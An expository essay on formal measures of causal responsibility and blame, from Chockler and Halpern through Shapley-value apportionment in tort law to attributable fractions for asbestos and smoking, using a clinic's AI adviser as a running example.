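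The degree of responsibility also depends on how the modeller groups the other causes. If one variable represents the other ten voters in the 11–0 election, a single change makes the remaining vote decisive, and that vote's degree rises from 1/6 to 1/2. A model of the clinic could group causes this way by accident. Suppose ten consultants each independently choose the drug that the AI recommends. The advice gets 1/11 if the model lists the consultants separately and 1/2 if it uses one variable for the whole panel.

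Chockler and Halpern suggest that weights could solve this problem, and could also help when contributions differ in size. In their example, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can hold only 999. They give both people a degree of 1/2 and propose weighting each by the load. But removing either load would have saved the porch, so their formula gives both people a degree of 1, with or without weights. If the porch could hold less than 100 pounds, so that either load was enough to collapse it, the weighted degrees would be 9/10 and 1/10. There is no obvious unit, like pounds, for weighing a recommendation against a doctor's judgement.

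### Blame and the firing squad

When we calculate an agent's degree of responsibility, we assume that we know all the relevant facts. The degree of blame also takes into account what the agent knew. It is the agent's average degree of responsibility across the situations the agent considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely the agent thought each one was.

Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle has live bullets and nine have blanks, and nobody knows which is which. All ten fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But each thought there was one chance in ten that his rifle had the live bullets, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the man with the live bullets had been certain that he was firing blanks, his degree of blame would have been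 0.

Blame can therefore depend on whose knowledge we use and at what time. Chockler and Halpern distinguish what the agent believed before acting, what the agent should have believed, and what the agent believes afterwards, and note that different legal theories have treated each of these as relevant. In their example from Glenn Shafer, Joe sprays insecticide on his cornfield, which raises his neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs the neighbour $300, so before anyone is ill, the spraying costs him $30 on average. Once he has caught a cold, the chance that he would have avoided it without the spraying is 1/3. Joe's degree of blame is then also 1/3, which suggests damages of $100.

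### The cost of acting otherwise

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define blame differently. They compare the action a with an alternative a′ and ask how much more likely the action made the outcome φ:

δ = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′))

The probabilities are the ones the agent assigned before acting. A better alternative matters only if it improves the outcome in question. Suppose six people are expected to die, and pulling a lever would reduce the sixth person's chance of dying to 0.2 but would not help the other five. A bystander who does nothing has some blame for the sixth death but none for the other five.

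For the marksmen, δ equals the degree of blame, since each shot raises the chance of death by 1/10. The two measures differ when the harm could have happened without the action. Suppose the clinic's AI recommends a harmful drug. In eight of ten such cases, the doctor has already chosen the same drug, and in the other two she would have chosen a safe one without the advice. The advice has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 in the eight cases and 1 in the other two, so its degree of blame is the average, 0.6. But the advice raises the chance of harm only from 0.8 to 1, so δ is 0.2.

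If the doctor always made the same mistake as the AI, δ would be 0 for each of them, even though together they could have prevented the harm. Friedenberg and Halpern's measure of group blame, which belongs with the next section's methods, addresses this problem.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also make an allowance for cost. Suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. His doing nothing made Tom's death certain when it was avoidable, so δ is 1, yet we don't usually blame him. They therefore multiply δ by

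(N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0))/N

where c is the cost of an action to the agent, which can include effort, time, distress or danger. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and a larger N gives cost less weight. The agent's overall blameworthiness is the highest result for any available alternative.

Suppose a doctor can accept a recommendation at once, with a 5% chance of harm, or spend half an hour checking it, with a 1% chance. Then δ, the difference between the two chances, is 0.04. If checking costs her one unit more than accepting, her blameworthiness is 0.03 when N is 4 and almost 0.04 when N is 100. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of N is somewhat subjective, so two people who agree on all the facts can disagree about how much the doctor's workload excuses her.

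### What an AI adviser knew

Both measures of blame require a list of situations with a probability for each. Beckers regards Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness as very similar to the epistemic condition on moral responsibility, which concerns what the agent knew or could have foreseen. We can at least ask a doctor what she expected, but for software the probabilities could come from several sources, which can give very different results.

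One option is to use the software's own estimates. An overconfident system would then escape blame, like the marksman who was sure he had blanks. The more it underestimated a danger, the less blame it would get, so this method would reward poor calibration.

Blame could instead depend on what the system should have estimated from the information it had. If the patient's notes record high blood pressure and the medical literature reports that the drug is dangerous for such patients, the degree of blame is high whatever the software calculated. This standard avoids the question of whether software has beliefs, but someone must still decide which information counts. A system that reads only the latest note would get less blame than one that reads the whole file, even though limiting what it reads may have been the real mistake.

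The developers may also have had information that the software lacked, such as a high error rate for patients of this kind. A measure of blame based on their knowledge is reasonable, but it applies to their decision to release the software, and the alternatives include delaying the release or adding a warning.

The allowance for cost is harder to apply to a recommendation system. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure cost by the agent's own preferences, and the system may have no relevant ones. If we count only computing time, a second check takes so little that cost hardly reduces the system's blame for skipping it. If we also count the doctor's time, a system that interrupts her less often is less to blame for the dangers it misses.

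### The pie fallacy

The degrees for the two-opinions history add up to 2, so they can't be read as the advice's and other causes' shares of a single total. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman thinks it is a mistake to look for such shares. What he calls the pie fallacy is the assumption that every outcome comes with a fixed amount of responsibility, so that a larger slice for one person leaves less for the others. He argues that how responsible someone is depends only on facts about that person, the outcome and the connection between them, such as how much the person's act contributed, how freely they acted and what they could have foreseen.

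Kaiserman's main argument compares three killings. In the first, a lone gunman shoots a victim dead. In the second, another gunman's bullet strikes at the same moment, and either bullet would have been fatal. The first gunman acts just as he did alone, and his bullet is just as deadly, so Kaiserman concludes that he is no less responsible and that both men are fully responsible. In the third, the victim is so hardy that it takes both bullets to kill him. Each shot is only part of a sufficient cause, so each gunman is less responsible than a lone killer would be.

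| Case | Each gunman's degree of responsibility (Chockler and Halpern) | Each gunman's responsibility (Kaiserman) |
|---|---|---|
| One gunman | 1 | Full |
| Two gunmen, either bullet enough | 1/2 | Full |
| Two gunmen, both bullets necessary | 1 | Partial |

Kaiserman accuses Chockler and Halpern of the pie fallacy because they appeal to the idea that responsibility becomes more diffuse when many people vote the same way. This criticism applies more to that remark than to their formula. Their degrees of responsibility don't add up to a fixed total, and the first gunman would still get 1/2 if the second gun had gone off by accident with nobody holding it. His degree is lower because there is a backup, whether or not anyone is responsible for the backup.

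The more important disagreement is whether a backup should matter at all. Chockler and Halpern themselves quote a standard principle of American tort law that a defendant is no less responsible because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. That seems right for guilt, since a murderer shouldn't benefit from there being a second one. It seems less suitable for a clinic deciding whether its software is worth paying for, because having a competent doctor is a good reason to pay less.

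Kaiserman's argument also applies when one party acts through another, as an AI adviser acts through the person it advises. Suppose a man plants a bomb and lights the fuse, but the flame goes out. A passer-by who hates the same victim relights the fuse, and the bomb kills the victim. The bomber seems less responsible than if his own flame had reached the bomb. His responsibility would seem just as reduced if lightning had relit the fuse, so the passer-by's guilt can't explain the reduction. Kaiserman's explanation is that planting the bomb and lighting the fuse turned out not to be enough for the death, given the normal course of events.

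By this reasoning, a doctor's decision to follow advice does not automatically take responsibility away from the adviser. If doctors at the clinic normally follow the software, its recommendation may be enough to bring about the prescription. The advice does not reduce the doctor's responsibility either, as long as she acted on the reasons it gave her. Kaiserman makes an exception for someone under hypnosis, who is not responding to reasons at all. A doctor who accepts every recommendation without reading it arguably falls somewhere between these two cases.

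*Plural Causes* describes experiments in which people's judgements about several causes together could not be derived from the strength of each cause separately. This is another reason not to expect degrees to add up. Compensation payments, however, have to add up to the loss, so dividing a loss needs a rule designed for that purpose.

### Whether causation comes in degrees

The two columns of the table above rank the cases with two gunmen in opposite orders, and both orders look reasonable. In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, Sartorio uses a conflict of this kind to argue against measuring how much of a cause something is. She is writing about the ethics of war, where some theorists hold that civilians are not liable to attack because they contribute so little to an unjust war.

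Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, tries to answer a puzzle raised by Sartorio. A cause might count for more the closer it comes to being necessary for the outcome, or to being sufficient for it. Suppose you and several others shoot a victim at once, and any one bullet would kill him. Your shot is sufficient for his death but not necessary. Now suppose you are the only shooter, but a bird slows your bullet and also dislodges a boulder, and the victim dies only because both the bullet and the boulder hit him. Your shot is then necessary but not sufficient. Sartorio has no clear intuition about which shot contributed more, and concludes that degrees of causation are an illusion.

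The same conflict can arise within a single recovery. In the two-opinions history, the patient's adherence was necessary and the advice was not, so a measure of necessity ranks adherence higher. But if most patients finish their pills and few doctors find the right drug unaided, a measure of sufficiency ranks the advice higher, because recovery was likely given the advice but unlikely given only that the patient would take whatever he was prescribed.

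Demirtas replies that theories often conflict, and that this doesn't show their subject is unreal. Utilitarians and Kantians disagree about which actions are right, but few people conclude that there is no such thing as a right action. This is a good answer to the claim that degrees are an illusion, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the advice or the patient contributed more.

Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, argue that we don't need degrees of causation, because whatever makes one thing "more of a cause" than another, such as being closer to necessary, is enough of an explanation by itself. They call this "cutting out the middleman". If one person's waste accounts for nearly all the pollution in a lake and another's for a single drop, we can say that the first person caused more pollution without adding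 that he was more of a cause of the pollution.

They then argue that no single measure of degrees of causation could serve every purpose people want it for. Suppose one author of a paper had the idea for it, another spent the most hours on routine tasks, and a third wrote most of the words. These facts matter for different purposes, such as deciding whom to thank and who should do the revisions. The question of who contributed most overall has no sensible answer until someone specifies the kind of contribution.

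To show that the different measures can't be combined either, Baron and colleagues use a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Arrow was studying how to combine voters' preferences into one overall ranking. Applied to causes, the theorem shows that no method of combining rankings can always meet four conditions:

- It produces an overall ranking whatever the separate rankings are.
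- If every separate ranking puts one cause above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of two causes does not depend on how they compare with a third.
- No single ranking always decides the result.

The most ambitious argument against degrees, which relies on Arrow's theorem, does not rule out an overall degree of causation. The theorem applies to methods that use only the order in which each measure ranks the causes. If the measures provide numbers, and someone decides how much each measure should count, a weighted sum can meet all four conditions. The weights are hard to justify, though, and the example of the co-authors suggests that no single set would suit every purpose.

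On the other side, Demirtas argues that we should not deny that causation comes in degrees, since historians, doctors, courts and ordinary people constantly compare causes. A single graded notion of causation would explain all these comparisons. However, Demirtas explains different examples by different quantities: the energy that people transfer when they carry a table, the number of apples that each worker picks, and how much a rainstorm raises the probability of a car accident. Baron and colleagues can also easily explain the apple example by saying that one worker picked more apples. Goh (2023), in *It's Difficult to Explain Away the Appearance That Causation Comes in Degrees*, replies more narrowly that Sartorio has not adequately supported her claim that the appearance of degrees can be explained away.

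The best evidence for degrees of causation comes from psychology. Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, in *Degrees of Token Causality*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the Philosophy of Science Association, review experiments in which people rate how much particular events caused an outcome. Baron and colleagues suggest that a middling rating may only express uncertainty about whether something was a cause, but Illari and her co-authors cite an experiment about businesses dumping waste in which some participants were 100% confident that something was a weak cause. In studies of cooking contests where one high score was enough for the team to win, people gave each of three high scorers a lower rating than they gave a lone high scorer. Chockler and Halpern's approach predicts this pattern, since each of the three was further from being decisive than the lone scorer.

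These experiments make it hard to dismiss graded judgements as a product of the rating scale, but they don't show that the ratings measure only one thing. Ratings also vary with what the person intended and foresaw, and with how probable each cause was. If a prize requires both a six on a die and heads on a coin, people rate the six as more of a cause. When either of two events would have been enough, they rate the more probable one higher.

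Illari and colleagues accept that there may be no unique measure of degrees of causation, but argue that degrees are useful anyway. One map of the influences on obesity has 108 factors, and nobody could tell where to start from a list of them all. A person with diabetes whose blood sugar has dropped needs to know whether exercise, insulin or breakfast contributed most to the drop. Illari and colleagues also agree with Sartorio, and with Baron and colleagues, that degrees of causation cannot settle degrees of moral responsibility. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether the useful measures should be called degrees of causation.

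Blood sugar is a quantity, so it makes sense to ask how much of the drop was due to exercise. The clinic's patient is either well or not, so there is no amount of recovery to divide. Rather than call the advice half a cause, the clinic would give more information by reporting that the recovery was one change away from depending on the advice, or that its doctors find the right drug on their own in eight cases out of ten.

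## A loss caused by several wrongdoers: dividing it with the Shapley value

Mrs Webb had polio as a small child, which left her with a vulnerable leg. In 1994 she tripped in a forecourt that her employer, Barclays Bank, had neglected to maintain. The hospital that treated her advised her to have the leg amputated above the knee, and she agreed. A few months later, other doctors reported that she had not needed the operation. The bank paid her £165,953 for all of her injuries and then asked the hospital trust to contribute.

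The English Court of Appeal decided in 2001 how much each of the two wrongdoers should pay. Degrees of responsibility would not have helped, because the two shares had to add up to exactly £165,953. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, use the case to argue that judges already follow a method from game theory without realising it. Lloyd Shapley published the method in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of people produce together.

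### Averaging over every order

The participants are the people who share the total. A coalition is any group of them, including a single person or everyone. The worth of a coalition S, written v(S), is what its members would have produced without the others. In a lawsuit, v(S) is the damage that would have occurred if only the members of S had acted wrongly.

Suppose the participants join one at a time. A participant's marginal contribution is the amount that joining adds to the coalition's worth, and it depends on who is already there. The Shapley value is a participant's average marginal contribution over all the orders in which they could join. For participant i out of n participants, it is

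φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every coalition S that does not include i, and s is the number of members in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

In the clinic's two-opinions history, the participants are the advice (A), the doctor's judgement (D) and the patient's adherence (P). A coalition is worth 1 if the patient would recover with only its members, and 0 if he wouldn't. In each order, one participant's arrival raises the worth from 0 to 1:

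| Order of joining | Whose arrival brings about the recovery |
|---|---|
| A, D, P | Patient |
| A, P, D | Patient |
| D, A, P | Patient |
| D, P, A | Patient |
| P, A, D | Advice |
| P, D, A | Doctor's judgement |

The patient therefore gets 2/3, and the advice and the doctor's judgement get 1/6 each. The patient gets the most because there is no recovery without him, whereas the advice and the judgement can replace each other.

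There are many other ways to divide a total. The usual argument for this one is that it alone meets four conditions, or axioms:

- **Adding up.** The shares sum to the worth of the whole group. Game theorists call this efficiency.
- **Symmetry.** Two participants who would add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- **Nothing for a non-contributor.** A participant who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
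- **Additivity.** If the same people divide two totals, each person's share of the combined total is the sum of that person's shares of the two.

Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists only three axioms, because Shapley's original version of the first also covered non-contributors.

The clinic example shows why only one rule satisfies all four axioms. Its worths are the sum of two simpler games minus a third. In the first game, a group is worth 1 if it includes both A and P, and 0 otherwise. In the second, it must include both D and P, and in the third, all three. D contributes nothing in the first game, and A and P are interchangeable, so the first three axioms give A and P 1/2 each. By the same reasoning, D and P get 1/2 each in the second game, and all three get 1/3 in the third. By additivity, the advice gets 1/2 + 0 − 1/3 = 1/6 in the clinic example, and the patient gets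 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3. Every game can be broken down into simple games in this way, so the axioms determine the shares in every game.

### Who is on the list

In the advice-first history, the doctor never forms a judgement, so we can leave D off the list. The advice and the patient's adherence each contribute only if the other is present, so they get 1/2 each. This assumes that without the advice nobody would have chosen the drug. In fact the doctor would have chosen it independently, and if we count that, the patient would have recovered without the advice, so adherence gets the whole share and the advice gets nothing. The division therefore depends on the baseline, which is what we suppose would happen in place of an action.

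Adding participants changes the shares too. A pharmacist had to dispense the drug, and the patient could not have recovered otherwise.

| Participants and baseline | Advice | Doctor's judgement | Patient | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-opinions history | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | Not listed |
| Advice-first history, nobody chooses the drug without the advice | 1/2 | Not listed | 1/2 | Not listed |
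| The same, with the pharmacist listed | 1/3 | Not listed | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Advice-first history, the doctor works it out without the advice | 0 | Not listed | 1 | Not listed |

How we group the causes affects the Shapley value even more than it affected degrees of responsibility. If ten consultants each choose the drug that the AI recommends, the advice's share is 1/132 when we list the consultants separately and 1/6 when we list them as one panel.

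In a lawsuit, the law largely determines who can be assigned a share of the loss. Mrs Webb's polio was also a cause of her injuries, but the bank could not assign any of the damages to it. No similar rule limits who might deserve credit for a patient's recovery. A vendor could raise the AI advice's share from 1/3 to 1/2 by treating the pharmacist as part of the background, without saying anything false about what happened.

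### One injury after another

Mrs Webb's case is what Ferey and Dehez call a sequential liability game, in which each wrong adds damage that it could not have caused without the earlier ones. The court valued the damage from the fall at £53,945 and the further damage from the amputation at £112,008. The bank's negligence alone would therefore have caused £53,945 of damage. The hospital's alone would have caused none, because there would have been no injury to treat, and the two together caused £165,953.

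The bank and the hospital can join in only two orders. If the bank joins first, it contributes £53,945 and the hospital contributes £112,008. If the hospital joins first, it contributes nothing and the bank contributes the full £165,953. The averages are £109,949 for the bank and £56,004 for the hospital, so the bank pays for the fall and half of the amputation.

With more wrongdoers, each one shares the damage they added equally with everyone who came before. If three successive wrongs add £60,000, £30,000 and £30,000, the wrongdoers pay £85,000, £25,000 and £10,000. Nobody pays for damage that occurred before their own wrong. Some other rules have stranger results. One charges each wrongdoer for all the damage that would have been avoided without them, then takes the same amount off each bill so that the bills add up to the total damage. Under that rule, the third wrongdoer pays less if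 the second does more harm.

The court thought the hospital was much more responsible for the amputation than the bank, so it assigned 75% of the amputation's cost to the hospital and 25% to the bank. The bank's final share was £81,947 and the hospital's was £84,006. This division is a weighted Shapley value, which drops the symmetry axiom so that participants with the same marginal contributions can pay different amounts.

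Ferey and Dehez show that the same method matches the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute. Under the Restatement, a jury first divides the damage by causation, into parts caused by different people or groups. It then divides each part by responsibility, among those who caused it. In one example, a driver negligently hits a guardrail, a defective latch lets the car door open, and a passenger is thrown out. The jury must decide how badly the passenger would have been hurt if the door had stayed shut. The driver pays for that injury, and the driver and the car's manufacturer share the cost of the rest by percentage. The method takes the worth of each coalition from the first step and the weights from the second.

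This match is weaker evidence about how courts reason than it may seem. Ferey and Dehez prove that in sequential cases, some set of weights fits any division in which no group of wrongdoers pays less than the damage it would have caused alone or more than the damage it added. The court could have charged the hospital anything from nothing to £112,008 and still matched a weighted Shapley value. The theory rules out only awards outside that range, such as making the hospital pay for the fall. It doesn't supply the weights. Its main practical use is to separate the finding about causation from the judgement about fault, so that people can see what weights an award implies and argue about them.

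### More causes than the harm needed

A second article by Ferey and Dehez, *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (2016), covers harms that would have happened even without some of the people involved. Suppose two careless campers start fires that merge and burn down a lodge, and either fire would have been enough. Each camper's marginal contribution to the pair is zero, so neither is liable under the but-for test, which considers only that contribution. The Shapley value also includes the damage each fire would have done alone, so each camper pays half.

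Another of Ferey and Dehez's examples has the same structure as the clinic's two-opinions history. Three firms pour 50, 30 and 30 units of a chemical into a salmon pond, and anything above 75 units kills the fish. The largest polluter is in the patient's position, because the fish survive without its 50 units, and adding either of the other firms' 30 units to its 50 is enough to kill them. Under the Shapley value, it pays 2/3 of the loss and the others pay 1/6 each. Under the but-for test, it would pay for everything, although it could not have killed the fish alone. Ferey and Dehez think that could hardly be fair.

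However, this conflicts with the limit from their first article, that nobody may pay more than the damage they added. Neither small polluter added any damage to what the other two firms would have caused, so under that limit the largest firm must pay for everything. With the two fires, the limits contradict each other, since each camper would have caused the whole loss alone but added nothing to what the other would have caused. Anyone who uses the Shapley value for overdetermined harm therefore has to give up a principle that the first article presents as fundamental to fair apportionment. The same choice arises in the clinic, because if the advice may get no more credit than it added, it gets none in the two-opinions history.

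The Shapley value also gives a definite answer to the conflict that Sartorio found between being necessary and being sufficient. Suppose three people leave weights of 6, 3 and 3 units on a bridge that collapses under 16 units, and a train weighing 10 units crosses it. Either the largest weight alone or the two smaller ones together would be enough to make the bridge collapse under the train. The shares are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The largest weight, which was sufficient but not necessary, gets the same share as the largest polluter, which was necessary but not sufficient. The shares are equal because of how the rule averages, so they give no reason to believe that the two kinds of importance are equal.

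Ferey and Dehez took the idea of measuring causal contribution with game theory from Braham and van Hees's *Degrees of Causation* (2009), which starts from the NESS test. An act either was or was not a necessary element of a particular sufficient set, but it may be necessary to several such sets, and Braham and van Hees argue that this makes its overall contribution larger.

The clinic's two-opinions history has three sufficient sets: the advice and the patient's adherence, the doctor's judgement and the adherence, and all three together. The adherence is necessary to all three sets, while the advice and the judgement are each necessary to one. Shares in proportion to these counts are 3/5 for the patient and 1/5 each for the advice and the doctor. The measure that Braham and van Hees prefer is a version of the Penrose–Banzhaf index, which political scientists use to measure voting power by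 how often a vote is decisive. A stricter form of the NESS test allows no superfluous members in a set. This excludes the set of all three and changes the shares to 1/2 for the patient and 1/4 each for the others.

The advice gets 1/6, 1/5 or 1/4, depending on the method of counting. Under all three methods, the shares add up to 1, the advice and the judgement are treated alike, and a non-contributor gets nothing. Only the Shapley value is also additive, so choosing 1/6 over 1/5 depends on accepting that axiom.

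### Dividing a group's blame

The measure of blameworthiness in the previous section depends on how much one agent's action raised the chance of harm. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, give an example where this measure fails. A hundred fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. All of them overfish and the fish die out, but each fisherman's blameworthiness is close to 0 because he expected ten others to overfish, so his own restraint would have changed almost nothing.

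Friedenberg and Halpern therefore measure the blameworthiness of the group first, by how much the fishermen could have reduced the chance of harm by coordinating, with an allowance for how difficult that would have been. The group has little blame if no two fishermen speak the same language, but a lot if they could easily have agreed to fine anyone who overfished. Each smaller group also has a degree of blameworthiness, based on what its members could have arranged. These degrees serve as the worths of the coalitions, and the Shapley value divides the whole group's blame among its members.

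This solves the problem of a doctor who always makes the same mistake as the AI. If changing both their choices would have had no cost, the pair's blameworthiness is 1, and each gets 1/2. If the cost would have been a quarter of N, which sets the weight given to cost, the pair's blameworthiness is 3/4, and each gets 3/8.

A larger example shows how much depends on people's beliefs. A committee of seven rejects a bill that needed four votes, with at least five members voting against it. One member who voted no thought each of her six colleagues had a 60% chance of voting for the bill. She also thought every member who joined a lobbying effort would raise everyone's chance by five percentage points. On these beliefs, the whole committee's blameworthiness is 0.390 and hers is 0.073. If switching her vote had cost her 500 units instead of 2,000, hers would have been 0.120. A member with the same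 beliefs who voted for the bill still gets 0.022, since she could have lobbied the others.

If the first member had thought that lobbying was less effective, at three points per person, the committee's blameworthiness would have fallen to 0.317. Her own would have risen to 0.079, because her vote mattered more when the group could achieve less by lobbying.

Each of these figures uses one member's beliefs and costs. The shares add up to the group's total only if we calculate all of them from the same point of view. Friedenberg and Halpern leave open whether to use a member's own beliefs or the beliefs society thinks a reasonable person would have had.

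They also discuss an objection from the philosopher David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to a good stew. The flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so no ingredient is responsible for a particular portion of it. Cooper would presumably reject the adding-up requirement for blame, as would anyone who accepts the argument about the pie fallacy. Compensation is different. Even Alex Kaiserman, who named the pie fallacy, argues in *Partial Liability* (2017) that defendants should be liable only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to causing the loss. Baron and colleagues explain his view of contribution with the example of people surrounding a tree. None of them surrounds it alone, but one can contribute more than another.

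### How the rule affects the care people take

A rule for dividing losses can also affect how much loss occurs. Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, consider two firms on a river. If both pollute, 100 fish die, and if only one does, 70 die. Each fish is worth one unit of money, and each firm can prevent its own pollution for 49 units. Society is better off if both firms prevent their pollution, because this costs 98 units and saves fish worth 100.

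Under the but-for rule, a careless firm pays only for the fish that would have lived if it had taken care. When both firms pollute, that is 30 fish each. Neither firm will spend 49 units to avoid a bill for 30, so both may go on polluting. If one firm takes care, the other faces a bill for 70 and will take care too. Both outcomes are stable, and economists had tended to focus on the one in which both firms take care.

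Under the Shapley value, each firm pays for 50 fish, the average of the 30 it killed given the other's pollution and the 70 it would have killed alone. That is just enough to make prevention worthwhile. Lando and Schweizer prove more generally that if the wrongdoers' payments always cover the victim's whole loss, the firms take the efficient amount of care in every stable outcome. The Shapley value meets this condition because its shares add up to the whole loss. Holding people liable under the NESS test meets it too, so incentives alone give no reason to prefer one over the other.

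The two rules differ sharply when one mistake cancels another. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug that would kill the patient, and a nurse forgets to give it. The patient survives but gets worse for lack of treatment. Lando and Schweizer count the death as a loss of 10 and the setback as a loss of 1:

| | Harm added if the other had taken care | Harm added given the other's mistake | Shapley value |
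|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Nurse | 1 | −9 | −4 |

The shares add up to the actual loss of 1, but the doctor's share is five times the loss and the nurse's is negative. Since the patient lost only 1, the doctor would pay 1 and the nurse nothing. Under the NESS test, the nurse would pay the full 1, because the doctor's drug did not contribute to the setback. Lando and Schweizer prefer the Shapley result, partly because it discourages the more dangerous mistake.

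These results assume that the wrongdoers act at the same time. Ferey and Dehez report that when wrongdoers act in turn, the best incentives may require payments that total more than the loss. In Mrs Webb's case, that could mean charging the bank the full £165,953 and the hospital another £112,008. An AI system and the doctor who reads its advice also act in turn, so shares that add up to the loss may not give both the developer and the doctor enough reason to take care.

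### What additivity and the averages mean

Ferey and Dehez defend additivity with an example of two fish farms. Polluters A and B destroy one, and polluters B and C destroy the other. Under an additive rule, each polluter pays the same total whether a court hears the two claims together or separately, so nobody can gain by joining or splitting them. This is a good reason to use an additive rule for money, since two bills add up. Blame may work differently, since a person who harms the same victim twice may deserve more blame than the total for the two harms judged separately.

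H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that adding up, symmetry and monotonicity uniquely determine the Shapley value, without assuming additivity. Monotonicity means that a person's share isn't lower in one case than in another if none of their marginal contributions is lower. Friedenberg and Halpern rely on this version for blame. It avoids the difficulty of saying what it means to add two cases together, but anyone who thinks a person's share should also depend on how badly the others behaved will reject it.

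Neyman (1989) proved in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* that the axioms only have to hold for the game in question, the smaller games within it, and the games made by adding and subtracting these. This answers a different worry, that additivity makes the division of one loss depend on unrelated cases.

The game theorist Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes the value as an "a priori evaluation" of a player's prospects in a game, but a court looks back at events whose order it often knows. Mrs Webb fell before the hospital gave its advice, yet half of the average comes from an order in which the hospital joins first. The orders are only a way of weighting the coalitions and do not describe possible histories. Once they are read this way, however, the most intuitive reason for giving each order the same weight is gone, and only the case for the axioms is left to justify it.

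### Estimating what each coalition would have done

Only the worth of the whole group can be observed. The worth of every smaller coalition is an estimate of what would have happened without some of the participants, and the number of estimates grows quickly. Three participants form seven coalitions, and ten form 1,023. Sequential cases are much easier because they require knowing only how much damage each wrong added.

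Courts sometimes make such estimates. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric*, a 1932 American case, a boy lost his balance high on a bridge, grabbed an electric company's exposed wires and died. The court held that the company owed only what his prospects were worth once he was already falling towards the rocks. In other cases, courts have found the damage impossible to divide. Lando and Schweizer cite one from Texas, in which two polluters killed the fish in a lake and the court held them jointly liable.

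In the clinic, the difficult estimate is the worth of the doctor's judgement and the patient's adherence without the advice. In the two-opinions history it is 1, because she had already chosen the drug. If nobody recorded what she thought beforehand, we might have only a probability q that she would have found the drug herself. Using q as the worth of that coalition, the advice's share is

(3 − 2q)/6

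The advice's share is 1/6 if the doctor was certain to find the drug and 1/2 if she had no chance. If doctors like her find it in eight cases out of ten, the advice gets about 0.23, her judgement 0.13 and the patient 0.63. These shares are less precise than they look because they depend on applying a success rate for many doctors to one doctor treating one patient.

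## A cancer after asbestos and smoking: what statistics say about one case

Epidemiologists, who study disease in populations, have long had to apply rates for many people to one person. Their classic example is lung cancer in men who both smoked and worked with asbestos. Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman (1979), in *Asbestos Exposure, Cigarette Smoking and Death Rates*, compared North American insulation workers with more than 73,000 men who had worked with other dusts, fumes or chemicals. A table in VCU's *Age Standardized Lung Cancer Death Rates for Cigarette Smoking and/or Occupational Exposure* reproduces their results. The figures are lung cancer deaths per 100,000 man-years, adjusted for age, where a man-year is one man observed for one year:

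| | Non-smokers | Smokers |
|---|---|---|
| No asbestos work | 11 | 123 |
| Asbestos work | 58 | 602 |

In *Latency of Asbestos Disease among Insulation Workers*, Selikoff, Hammond and Seidman found little increase in cancer deaths during the first 15 years or so after a man started insulation work. Lung cancer peaked 30 to 35 years after he started.

### Fractions that add up to 170%

An attributable fraction is the proportion of cases that would not have occurred without an exposure. Among the asbestos workers who smoked, the death rate was 602. Without the asbestos it would have been 123, so 479 of the 602 deaths, or 80%, are attributable to asbestos. Without the smoking it would have been 58, so 544 deaths, or 90%, are attributable to smoking, which brings the sum of the two fractions to 170%.

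The arithmetic is correct. Of the 602 deaths, 11 would have occurred with neither exposure. Asbestos alone adds 47 and smoking alone adds 112. The remaining 432 deaths, or 72%, occur only when a man has both exposures. Each fraction includes all 432.

*Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* describes a method that the statisticians Eide and Gefeller proposed to make the fractions add up. The method removes the exposures one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the fall in the death rate from removing each exposure, as in the Shapley value. The result is called the average attributable fraction.

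| Order of removal | Fall due to asbestos | Fall due to smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos first | 602 − 123 = 479 | 123 − 11 = 112 |
| Smoking first | 58 − 11 = 47 | 602 − 58 = 544 |
| Average | 263 | 328 |
| Share of the 602 deaths | 44% | 54% |

The remaining 2% are deaths that would have occurred anyway. With many exposures, there are too many orders to work through (ten exposures have more than 3.6 million), so *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* recommends averaging over at least 1,000 orders picked at random.

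Averaging gives each exposure half of the 432 deaths that needed both. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, conclude that dividing compensation for such deaths is a legal problem, not a scientific one. Because both exposures were necessary, data on death rates cannot show that an equal split is better than any other. When they wrote, the party responsible for the asbestos usually paid the full compensation.

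The shares also depend on whose death rates one uses. Markowitz and colleagues compared 2,377 insulators with 54,243 other manual workers. According to The ASCO Post, a cancer news outlet, asbestos multiplied the lung cancer death rate by 5.2 among non-smokers, and asbestos and smoking together multiplied it by more than 28. Smoking alone multiplied it by 10.3, according to Healio (2013). *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk*, which pooled 17 studies published up to 2015, found smaller effects. The first three columns of the table below compare each group with people who had neither exposure. The pooled figures are odds ratios, which are close to ratios of rates when a disease is rare.

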